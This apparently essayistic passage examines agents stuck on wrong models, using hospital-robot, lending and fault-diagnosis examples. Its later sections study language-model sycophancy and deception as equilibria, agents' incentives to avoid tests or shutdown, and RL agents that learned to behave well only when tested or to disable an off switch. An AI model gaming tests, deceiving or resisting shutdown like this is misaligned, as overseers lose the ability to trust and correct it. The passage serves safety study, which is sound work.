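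The paper stated in 2024 that all leading language models used a KL penalty. In July 2025, *Scaling Up RL* cited several papers that favoured removing it when training models to reason. It keeps the penalty itself, but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained model. This lets the model continue to improve, but after each reset the penalty no longer measures distance from the original imitative model.

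More recent results on KL penalties are mixed. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), steering training towards solutions where the reward is more accurate worked better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used a KL penalty to preserve a model's default character. The penalty cut the rate at which the model exploited its reward from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% on every system prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. This is strong evidence that keeping a model close to its default behaviour can prevent cheating in conditions that engineers can test. It doesn't address the 2024 argument, which concerns situations that nobody has tested.

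Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the mentor but change the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent gives some probability to a large negative reward. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose from a novel scheme, and it defers to the mentor when its predicted value drops. Their safety result is that the agent's optimizer doesn't trigger any simple event before the mentor has.

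The problem described in the 2024 paper comes from adding an optimizer to an imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a highly capable imitator of humans would by itself pose a risk of human extinction.

### What remains untested about the mentor

The cautious imitator doesn't test its model of the mentor where all the shortlisted models agree. Suppose the porter goes west 75% of the time and east 25%, which matches neither model A nor model B. The porter's answers slightly favour A, so the robot will probably settle on A and stop asking at that junction. It then goes west there 90% of the time and never learns of the mistake, because it no longer sees the porter choose. The robot also has no world model, so it can't tell whether the porter's habits work well.

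The agent that asks about unfamiliar situations also asks random questions in familiar ones, which keeps testing its predictions there. These questions can reveal that the mentor acts differently in two situations that the distance measure does not distinguish, but this takes time. With one dimension and a million steps, the agent asks a random question on about 3% of steps. If the floor is flooded on one step in 10,000 and the distance measure ignores water, the robot meets about 100 flooded floors and asks about three of them. Even when it asks, it takes its own proposed action before it can use the answer.

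The reward-seeking agent can't ask a mentor once its training data are complete. Its imitation model remains untested in every situation the mentor never faced, and the optimizer may steer towards those situations. The KL penalty can't reveal the problem, because it depends on the same imitation model. For example, the silent teacher stayed within its KL budget in every conversation.

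## An agent that grows cautious when its model fits badly

The cautious imitator stops asking its mentor once its candidate models agree, even on something false. An agent could instead measure how badly its best model fits the data, and take fewer risks as the fit gets worse. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes such an agent mathematically. The agent uses this measure of fit directly when it values each action, rather than using it to trigger a separate alarm.

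### Two ways to settle on a wrong model

Without such a check, an agent that learns from its own actions can settle on a wrong model in two ways. The first is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent takes the action its beliefs favour. Its beliefs are exactly right about that action's results but may be wrong about actions it never takes.

Suppose the hospital robot needs 6 minutes by the east corridor. The west corridor takes 3 minutes if the fire door is open and 8 if it is shut. The robot estimates a 10% chance that the door is open, so it expects the west corridor to take 7.5 minutes and goes east. The true chance is 50%, so the west corridor would take 5.5 minutes on average. Every trip east takes the predicted 6 minutes, and the robot never changes its estimate for the door. Esponda and Pouzo point out that this can happen even if the right model is among the agent's candidates.

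The second is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2016) introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. Here too the agent takes the action that is best given its beliefs. But its beliefs need only be the best fit among the models it considers, even if all of them are wrong. The best fit is the model with the smallest average KL divergence from the truth, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it.

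In one of their examples, a seller charges a price of either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high price, so average revenue is 68 and 20 respectively. The seller believes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the seller's ranges.

If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This model predicts sales at 2 exactly, but it also predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the seller switches to 10. After many days at 10, every model that fits predicts revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2, so the seller switches back.

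In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 on 35 days out of 36. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 3⅓, which predicts revenue of about 67 at either price. It predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price, but the true average is 2. With the random variation in the example, the data provide about 0.52 nats of evidence per day against this model, enough to reach odds of 100 to 1 against it in nine days. Unlike the robot's error about the door, the seller's error shows up in the data, but the seller still does not react because Bayes' rule compares only the models on the list.

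### Caution that rises with misfit

Lanzani gives an example of how costly this can be. At each toss of a coin, an agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.4. Because 0.4 fits the tosses better, the agent becomes certain of it and bets on tails forever, losing 0.2 per toss on average.

Lanzani's agent values actions differently:

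value of an action = Σ belief in q × min over p of [ expected payoff under p + KL(p ‖ q) / λ ]

The sum is over the agent's models q. For each one, the agent looks for a distorted prediction p that would make the action turn out badly. The KL term penalizes distortion, so p can depart far from q only if this lowers the payoff by more than the penalty. The parameter λ measures the agent's concern that its models are wrong. When λ is close to zero, the penalty for distortion is very large and the agent uses the expected payoff. When λ is very large, the penalty is close to zero, and the value falls to that of the worst outcome possible under the model.

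The minimum has a simple formula:

−(1/λ) × ln( average of e^(−λ × payoff) under q )

If the agent is certain that the chance of heads is 0.4, it values a bet on tails at 0.2 when λ is zero. The value falls to zero when λ is ln 1.5, or 0.41, and with any greater concern the agent declines the bet.

Economists had used this kind of criterion before with a fixed λ. Lanzani lets it depend on the evidence:

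λ = LLR / (c × t)

LLR is a log-likelihood ratio that compares the likelihood of the data under the agent's best model and under the best distribution in a much wider set. For coin tosses, that wider set can include every possible chance of heads, so the best fit is the observed frequency of heads. Here t is the number of steps, and c sets how much misfit the agent tolerates.

In the bet, LLR grows by about 0.081 nats per toss. With c = 0.1, λ settles at about 0.81 and the agent declines the bet. The agent only needs to know that its best model fits the tosses worse than the observed frequency of heads does, so it can decline without knowing the true chance of heads.

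### How strictly the agent judges its models

Lanzani calls the agent with this rule statistically sophisticated. A lenient agent's concern becomes negligible relative to the average misfit, LLR/t, while a demanding agent's concern grows without limit relative to it. The table shows approximate levels of concern in the coin bet for one example of each kind of rule.

| Agent | Rule for λ | After 100 tosses | After 10,000 tosses | Long-run choice |
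|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | LLR / t^1.5 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | Bets on tails |
| Sophisticated | LLR / 0.1t | 0.81 | 0.81 | Stays out |
| Demanding | LLR / √t | 0.81 | 8.1 | Stays out |

Lanzani proves what each type of agent can settle on when none of its models is exactly right about the action it ends up taking. A lenient agent can settle only on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern. A demanding agent can settle only on the action whose worst possible outcome is best. A sophisticated agent ends up between these two, with an action that is best for the level of concern that the action itself produces.

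If some model is exactly right about the action the agent settles on, the average misfit goes to zero and so does the sophisticated agent's concern. The result is a self-confirming equilibrium, so the hospital robot can lose all concern about its model and still be wrong about the fire door.

A demanding agent can give up a good bet over a trivial error. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.91 and the agent's best model has it at 0.9. Betting on heads earns 0.82 per toss on average, and the misfit is only about 0.0006 nats. But with the demanding rule in the table, λ keeps growing, and the agent stops betting after about 15 million tosses. The sophisticated agent's concern stays below 0.01, so it keeps betting.

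Lanzani makes a more general case for the sophisticated rule. For any small tolerance, some value of c gives the agent two guarantees. Its long-run average payoff falls at most slightly short of what it could secure whatever happened, and if its model is nearly right, it does nearly as well as it would by taking the best action. Rules that are always more lenient or always more demanding fail to provide one of these guarantees in some problems.

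However, the right value of c depends on the problem. The proof also assumes that the same model fits best whichever action the agent takes. It further assumes that learning the results of one action reveals what the model predicts for the others, which excludes cases like the fire door.

### A robot that speeds up and slows down

In the coin bet, the agent sees the same tosses whether it bets or not, so its concern stays high. But when the agent's actions determine what data it sees, acting cautiously can stop it from seeing the evidence that its model fits badly.

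Suppose the hospital robot can drive slowly or fast. A slow trip always takes the expected time. A fast trip saves 1 minute, unless the robot spills a sample and loses 3 minutes. The robot's only model gives a fast trip a 10% chance of a spill, but the true chance is 30%. The model therefore predicts that driving fast saves 0.6 minutes on average, but it actually loses 0.2 minutes.

With these numbers, the robot prefers to drive fast when λ is below 0.51 and slowly when it is above. Each fast trip provides 0.154 nats of evidence against the model on average, and each slow trip provides none. With c at 0.1, the robot's long-run concern depends on how often it drives fast:

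| Share of fast trips | Concern λ | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Fast |
| 20% | 0.31 | Fast |
| 33% | 0.51 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 0.77 | Slow |
| 100% | 1.54 | Slow |

The robot can't settle at either speed. While it drives slowly, all its predictions come true, so the average misfit falls and the robot speeds up. At the higher speed it spills more samples than predicted, so its concern rises and it slows down again. Once the robot has made many trips, a spill adds about 1.1 nats to LLR, while each slow trip raises the misfit it tolerates by only 0.05 nats. One spill can therefore keep the robot slow for about 20 trips.

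In the long run, the robot drives fast on about a third of its trips and loses an average of 0.07 minutes per trip. If c were 0.05, it would drive fast half as often, and if c were above 0.30, it would always drive fast. The bursting controllers also went through quiet and wild phases, but their estimates drifted, while this robot's model never changes.

Lanzani argues that agents have little reason to break such cycles, because the switches are partly random and the agent eventually becomes almost indifferent between the actions it alternates between. But this robot is almost indifferent only because its model underestimates spills. Each fast trip actually loses it 0.2 minutes on average, and if a spill could infect someone, the harm would be far greater.

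The cycle occurs because the robot pools evidence from both speeds. Its good predictions on slow trips are no evidence about spills at high speed, yet they make it less cautious about driving fast. A trigger that hands control to a porter could fail in the same way. If the porter always drives slowly, the model predicts well, the trigger resets, and the robot takes back control and speeds up.

The robot could keep a separate average for each speed. Its concern about fast trips would then stay at about 1.54 however many slow trips it made, and it would stop driving fast. But if the hospital later bought spill-proof containers, the robot would never find out, just as Dyna-Q never found the shortcut.

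### Cycles in monetary policy

Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain why central banks might alternate between aggressive and conservative policies. In his model, the bank wants both unemployment and inflation to be low, and its loss is the sum of their squares. An aggressive policy raises inflation and lowers unemployment.

Suppose a conservative policy gives average unemployment of 5% and no inflation, while an aggressive one gives 4.5% and 1%. Without random shocks, the losses are 25 and 21.25, so the aggressive policy looks better. The bank's model is right about these averages, but it leaves out the extra variability in inflation that an aggressive policy causes.

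The bank's model fits perfectly under the conservative policy, so its concern fades and it switches to the aggressive policy. Inflation then varies more than the model predicts, and the bank becomes concerned again. The aggressive policy also has worse extreme outcomes, so a sufficiently concerned bank returns to the conservative one. Lanzani proves that when c is small enough, the bank can never settle on either policy. He also finds that the bank tends to spend more time on the aggressive policy when inflation reduces unemployment more.

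Lanzani notes that this is consistent with policy cycles other economists have documented. But he doesn't fit the model to data, and a bank could also change policy because its leadership or the economy has changed. The result is therefore better evidence of how the rule works than of why central banks changed policy in the past. Under the rule, years of accurate forecasts under a conservative policy can lead a bank to try a policy its model describes badly.

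### Errors that cause no concern

The agent grows more concerned as its predictions fit worse, but that misfit may have little to do with the error that affects its choice. In one of Lanzani's examples, a taxpayer can earn 1 or 2 units of income. The average tax rate is 25% on the lower income and 50% on the higher, and earning the higher income takes effort worth 0.4. The lower income is really better, since it leaves 0.75 after tax and effort, compared with 0.60.

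The taxpayer wrongly believes that one flat rate applies to all incomes. After earning 2 and paying 50%, the taxpayer expects a lower income to leave only 0.50 and so keeps earning 2, which is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

Tax bills also vary at random. In Lanzani's example, the taxpayer's model has twice the true variance of the tax rate, a misfit of about 0.1 nats per bill. With c at 0.1, λ is about 1, enough to make the taxpayer choose the lower income. If the model had the right variance, the bills at the higher income would fit it perfectly, so concern would be zero and the taxpayer would go on earning too much. The taxpayer wrongly believes the rate is flat in both cases, and chooses the lower income only because of the unrelated error in the variance.

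Concern can also make a decision worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who does not realise that sellers ask more for better goods, and so bids too low. The buyer's model fits badly, which makes the buyer more cautious and may lead to an even lower bid, because a bid of zero cannot lose anything.

In every case, the agent still uses its own model to judge which action is safe. The minimum in Lanzani's criterion covers only outcomes to which the model gives nonzero probability. If the robot's model rules out a fall on the ramp, even a very high λ does not make the robot guard against one. Lanzani's theorems avoid this problem by assuming that every model gives nonzero probability to anything that can really happen.

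### Flattery and deception as equilibria

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses Berk–Nash equilibrium to explain why language models flatter and deceive people. Its first case is sycophancy, in which an agent agrees with a user who is wrong. The agent can either agree with the user or correct them, and it receives approval or disapproval. Its world model assumes that agreeing has probability θ of approval and correcting has probability 1 − θ. The agent therefore can't represent an environment where people usually approve of both.

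The best-fitting θ depends on what the agent does:

θ = (share agreeing × approval for agreeing) + (share correcting × disapproval for correcting)

The agent agrees when θ is above 0.5 and corrects when it is below. Xu and colleagues derive four main outcomes:

| True approval for agreeing | True approval for correcting | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Corrects the user |
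| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Can settle on either |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Keeps switching |

Suppose people approve 60% of the time when the agent agrees and 90% of the time when it corrects them. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, so it expects only 40% approval for corrections and keeps agreeing. Its prediction for agreeing is exactly right, so a self-check would find no error and Lanzani's rule would produce no concern.

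Their second case is deception. The agent can report honestly for a reward of 10, or deceive for a reward of 100 that becomes −100 if someone catches it. Deception pays on average only if the chance of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

Suppose the true chance is higher, but the agent can only believe the chance lies within a fixed range. The agent deceives forever if the whole range is below 0.45, and is always honest if the whole range is above it. If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium, but an agent that has never deceived may still believe the risk is low and try deceiving.

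The overconfident agent exposes its error by deceiving. If it can't believe the risk is above 10% and the true risk is 90%, each deception provides about 1.8 nats of evidence against its model, so a self-check could reach odds of 100 to 1 after about three attempts. Lanzani's rule would make this agent more honest, but its honest reports would fit the model perfectly and reduce its concern again. With c at 1, it would still deceive about once in 90 steps.

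### What the experiments with language models show

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They included each model's ten most recent choices and their results in every prompt instead of training the model. Each run lasted 50 steps.

In the sycophancy test, users made false statements, such as that the earth is flat. The models chose whether to agree with or correct the user, then randomly received a score of 0 or 1, with set probabilities for each choice. The results broadly matched the table. The models almost always corrected users when only corrections usually scored 1, and they switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both choices usually scored 0.

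Repeating a choice that scored 1 and changing after a 0 would produce a similar pattern. This much simpler rule requires no belief that approval for one choice means disapproval for the other. The researchers recorded what the models chose but not what scores they expected, so the results don't show which explanation is right. One could test this by giving a model results only for agreeing and asking how its expected score for corrections changes.

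The deception test is weaker evidence, because the prompts dictated the beliefs. The prompt for the overconfident agent put the risk of getting caught below 10% and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The models then deceived almost every time, even when they were certain to get caught. With a prompt that put the risk above 90%, they almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. This shows that the models followed their instructions, not that training gives language models beliefs that evidence can't change.

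The assumption behind the sycophancy result may not fit ordinary training either. Developers often ask people to compare two answers and pick the better one. If one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, exactly one wins, so their chances of winning add up to one, as the agent's model assumes. The agent then chooses honesty whenever people prefer it more than half the time. The trap appears only when people judge each answer separately. Reinforcement learning can also make high-scoring answers more likely without the language model predicting approval.

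Xu and colleagues propose to prevent deception by making the agent unable to believe that the risk is low, for example by setting a minimum for its estimate. An honest agent would never collect data that contradict this minimum, so the protection could last, much as the catastrophe models of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can. But the minimum has to be high enough for the stakes. With a minimum of 50%, the agent stays honest in the game above. If the reward for successful deception were 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would rise to 90%, and an agent that estimated the risk at 50% would deceive.

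## Testing the model on purpose, and what it costs

An agent that acts from caution, imitation or habit leaves some actions untried, so its errors about those actions stay hidden. The agent or its overseers can try some of these actions on purpose. Dyna-Q+ does this by giving a bonus for neglected actions, and engineers do it by adding noise to a controller's input. Lenders have long experience with such tests because their ordinary business hides the same kind of error.

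### What lenders never see

A bank knows every loan applicant's history, but it learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the outcome, or label, is missing for everyone the bank refuses. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study it in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and auditing.

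Retraining a model only on accepted cases can make it worse. In an example by Valdrighi and colleagues, every applicant would repay. A feature x is +1 for a tenth of them and −1 for the rest. The model estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with θ between 0 and some maximum, and the lender accepts anyone with a chance of at least 50%. If the lender saw every outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0, and it would accept everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the +1 group. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. With a maximum of 3, the model gives the refused applicants, who would all have repaid, a 5% chance of repaying.

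The direct remedy is to accept a few applicants at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a lender that granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. Of these borrowers, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those the lender accepted in the usual way.

The random loans also showed that the usual check, which measures accuracy on accepted applicants, was unreliable. Kozodoi and colleagues ranked 28 versions of a scoring model by that measure and then by accuracy on the random sample, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. When a model was trained as if every refused applicant would default, its accuracy improved slightly on accepted applicants but became much worse on the random sample.

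Such a sample is expensive. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same loans, assumes an average loan of $375 at 17% interest. If the lender recovers half the debt after a default, a loan with a 66% chance of default loses about $80 on average, so 1,967 such loans would cost the lender about $158,000. The study also estimates that a more accurate check, used to choose what share of applicants to accept, would add about $29 in profit per loan. A random sample that improved the check by that much would pay for itself after about 5,400 loans.

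Lenders can reduce the cost by testing less. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes lending to a few applicants who score below the usual cut-off but above a lower minimum. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, an 8% share of randomised exploration lowered the score by only about half a per cent. Neither approach reveals much about the cases it leaves out, such as applicants below the minimum.

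Statistical substitutes cost even less. Kozodoi and colleagues randomly draw an outcome for each refused applicant, using an earlier model's estimate of their chance of default, and average the results over many draws. On the real loans, this cut the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3, but they could measure the improvement only because they had the random sample. In the example where everyone would repay, the method would draw defaults for about 95% of the refused applicants and so support the wrong model.

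*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses differences between loan officers. If a bank assigns applications to officers at random, a lenient officer's loans show what happens to people a strict officer would refuse. The bank still learns nothing about applicants every officer refuses.

### When a trial can do lasting harm

A lender can afford random loans because each bad one costs little and the lender can carry on afterwards. Suppose instead that the hospital robot's model is wrong about a steep ramp, by 0.5 nats per trip. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 against the model takes about 9 trips. If each trip has a 1% chance of lasting harm, such as a fall that injures a patient, the chance of at least one such accident is

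1 − 0.99⁹ = 0.086, or about 9%

A smaller error is more dangerous to test for because detecting it takes more trials. At 0.02 nats per trip, the robot needs about 230 trips, and the chance of an accident rises to 90%. To keep the total risk of the nine-trip test at 1%, the hospital would need a ramp with a risk of about 0.11% per trip.

The test is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is wrong, multiplied by the gain from correcting it, exceeds 0.086 times the harm of an accident. If the model has a 50% chance of being wrong, the gain must exceed about 17% of that harm. The hospital also needs a reliable figure for the risk of each trip, and the 1% may be wrong if it comes from the model under test.

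### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

In a dangerous world, it is fatal for an agent to keep testing until no important error is left, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their proof is about asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in every environment a program can compute, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard once it does as well as the trap allows.

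According to the theorem, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either its actions eventually destroy it or it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that cannot destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act.

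The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings close to the maximum reward forever. It then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only ten times, although the situation in which it could try the plan keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the eleventh try and then gives the maximum reward forever. A program can compute this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
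3. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so it has the same experience in both environments and earns less than the maximum. In the second environment, it would pass up the maximum reward again and again, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. The agent therefore tries every plan infinitely often. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 100 tries is 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is below 0.01%.

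The second environment resembles the optimistic model that Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent could safely ignore, but an asymptotically optimal agent can't do the same. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that approach the best value only on average over time.

One objection is that no sensible designer would ask for this guarantee. A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper, pointed out that the guarantee covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that people can do well without preparing for that. The poster replied that we are only "pretty sure" the laws won't change, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Ordinary competence indeed doesn't require trying everything, but testing the ramp is still just as risky.

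Another commenter asked why designers don't use a Bayesian agent, which explores only when it expects a benefit. In the paper's example of such an agent, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.50 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Trying it again would then lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent stops testing and won't discover the change if the rewards start at step 500.

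The author answered that a Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better, but not necessarily correctly. How much it explores depends on its prior, and almost any policy is best under some prior.

The theorem also gives no timescale, and its second outcome can be harmless. A robot in a building where engineers have removed every serious hazard is "incapacitated" in the formal sense, though it may work well. Cohen and colleagues say the word doesn't suit a chess program. They compare good preparation to parents making a home safe enough for a child to explore.

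### Cheaper tests and what they miss

The paper's alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward. It has the same two performance guarantees as the pessimistic agent. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where some squares gave rewards and others were permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

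The guarantees don't cover Mentee's safety, because a wrong generalisation can still lead it into a trap when it acts for itself. A mentor also tests only the actions it is willing and able to take. Cohen and colleagues note that a person may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions just because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. If a porter steers the robot carefully down the ramp nine times, the hospital learns only that the ramp is safe at the porter's speed.

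Running the test in a simulator removes the physical risk, but the simulator is another model. If its designers copied the fire door from a plan that wrongly marks it as always shut, every simulated trip will repeat the mistake. The robot could instead run a small-scale test in the real world, such as taking the ramp slowly with an empty tray, but this would miss any problem that appears only at full speed or with a full load.

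Engineers who maintain machinery often use active fault diagnosis, in which they design an input solely to reveal faults. In passive fault diagnosis, they only watch the machine's normal operation. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) says that the added input should usually disturb the machine's useful output as little as possible. Suppose a tank has ten similar valves and an engineer suspects one of them. Adding random noise to all ten disturbs the tank's output about ten times as much as adding the same noise to the suspected valve alone, and gives no more evidence about that valve.

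*Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) starts from a list of conditions the machine might be in, such as being healthy or having a particular fault. For each condition, the method computes the range of possible measurements and rules the condition out if the actual measurement falls outside it. It then chooses inputs that separate the ranges, so that the measurements rule out wrong conditions sooner.

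This works well for faults on the list. If the real fault isn't listed, the measurements may rule out every listed condition, which at least exposes the problem. But it may also behave like a listed condition under the chosen input. If another of the ten valves sticks, a test aimed only at the suspected one may miss it.

Safety limits can also rule out every useful input. The proof in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) assumes that at least one permitted input can always provide information. If the robot's model is wrong only about what happens at full speed on the ramp, and the hospital forbids full speed there, no permitted test will reveal the error.

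### When an agent gains by avoiding the test

So far the agent has had no stake in the result. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, explains how shutdown could give it one. If shutdown means zero reward from then on, the agent benefits from preventing it when it expects positive future reward and from causing it when it expects negative future reward.

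The same reasoning applies to a test of the agent's model, but the conclusion depends on what happens after the model fails. Suppose the hospital robot estimates a 10% chance that its model is bad. It expects 0.6 reward per step with a good model and 0.4 with a bad one. Running the test loses no reward, and the test is always right.

| What the robot does | What happens if it fails | Expected reward per step |
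|---|---|---|
| Avoids the test | – | 0.58 |
| Takes the test | A porter takes over, and the robot still receives 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Takes the test | The hospital switches the robot off, and it receives 0 | 0.54 |

The robot has a reason to avoid the test only if it expects less reward after failing than it would get by carrying on with a bad model. If the porter does better and the robot receives the reward, the robot should welcome the test. A robot that is certain its model is right expects to pass, so it gains nothing by avoiding the test. False alarms would make the test less attractive, and so would a flawed reward that favours behaviour the porter would stop.

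All of this assumes that the agent accounts for the loss of control when it compares policies. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some learning methods don't. Q-learning, for example, values an action as if the agent will choose freely at the next step, so its estimate leaves out the effect of a supervisor overriding that choice.

They tested this in an environment where the agent works either in a simulation or in reality. In each, it can complete its task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each case. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent loses 3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it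 didn't choose. The last column follows from these rules.

| Learning method | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn more, found a policy that behaves well only when tested. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that actually occur, so it avoided the place with the supervisor but didn't hide its behaviour. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which values the next action its own policy would choose, ignored the supervisor. Each method ended with the same policy in all 100 training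 runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that ignored the supervisor arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

Ignoring intervention has a drawback. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment often replaced its actions with random ones. The two methods that left their off switch alone, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, drank the whisky, while the two that disabled the switch avoided it.

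The protection also depends on how engineers record an intervention. If they treat a failed test as part of the environment, for instance as a state with no further reward, a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid it like any other bad outcome. And the experiments used tiny environments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, among those that need modification to be indifferent to interruption.

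El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) warn in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents in a group can also learn from one another's interruptions. For agents that learn independently, they propose deleting the interrupted steps from the training data. This could do more harm than good for an agent with a world model, because supervisors often step in where the model has failed, and the deleted steps would then be the data it most needs.

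An agent may also learn to pass a check rather than avoid it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that if a lender trains its policy to look fair among accepted applicants, the policy can select applicants in a way that hides unfairness in the whole population. Similarly, a robot rewarded for accurate predictions would have a reason to keep going east.

Some agents explore too little even when nothing is at stake for them. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) let language-model agents choose which candidates to measure in a search for the best one. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 75% of its measurements on candidates it had already measured, and prompts with more explanation raised this to as much as 86%. Across all models and prompts, too little exploration accounted for at least 89% of the shortfall from the best possible result. Having overseers choose at least some of the tests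 is therefore safer.

### A trigger that reports untested ground

Overseers can choose tests only if they know what the agent has not tried. A trigger based on bad fit doesn't tell them, since it treats an untested prediction like a confirmed one. The alternative is to report two things for each combination of situation and action: how well the predictions have fitted, and whether there has been enough data to expose an error. A simple rule is to count a combination as tested when

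number of visits × smallest error worth finding ≥ ln 100

with the error in nats per visit. For errors of 0.5 nats, this again means about 9 visits. The hospital robot's report would then read "good fit, tested" for the east corridor and "untested" for the west. A separate program can count the visits from the robot's log, so the report doesn't depend on the robot's own judgement.

The robot never proposes going west, so an alarm that checks only proposed actions, like the one in an agent that asks when a situation is unfamiliar, would not go off here. The report therefore also has to list the actions the robot passes up.

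The obvious difficulty is the number of alarms. If five yes-or-no features describe a situation and the robot has two actions, there are 64 combinations. At 20 trips a day, visiting each combination nine times takes about a month, even if all come up equally often. With twenty features there are about two million combinations, and the same test takes 2,600 years. A porter who gets a call on nearly every trip will soon start approving the calls without looking.

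Using fewer features reduces the alarms, but the robot will treat a flooded floor as a dry one if nobody included water as a feature. There is no general rule for which features to keep, because that depends on what affects the outcome, and the robot's model may be wrong about that. The hospital can compare the groupings with its accident records, though these contain only accidents that have already happened.

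Another way to reduce the alarms is to consider how bad the outcome of an untested action could be. For refused applicants, Valdrighi and colleagues replace the unknown chance of repayment with a range, which can be as wide as 0 to 1, and train the model against an upper bound on the loss within that range. The hospital could similarly list the possible outcomes of each untested action and have the robot consider the worst one. The west corridor usually takes 6 minutes and at most 8, so the robot can try it without calling anyone. The ramp might end in a fall, so the robot should call the porter first. This still relies on somebody knowing the possible outcomes. If the hospital's list for the west corridor leaves out a staircase behind the fire door, the robot will try that corridor without calling anyone.
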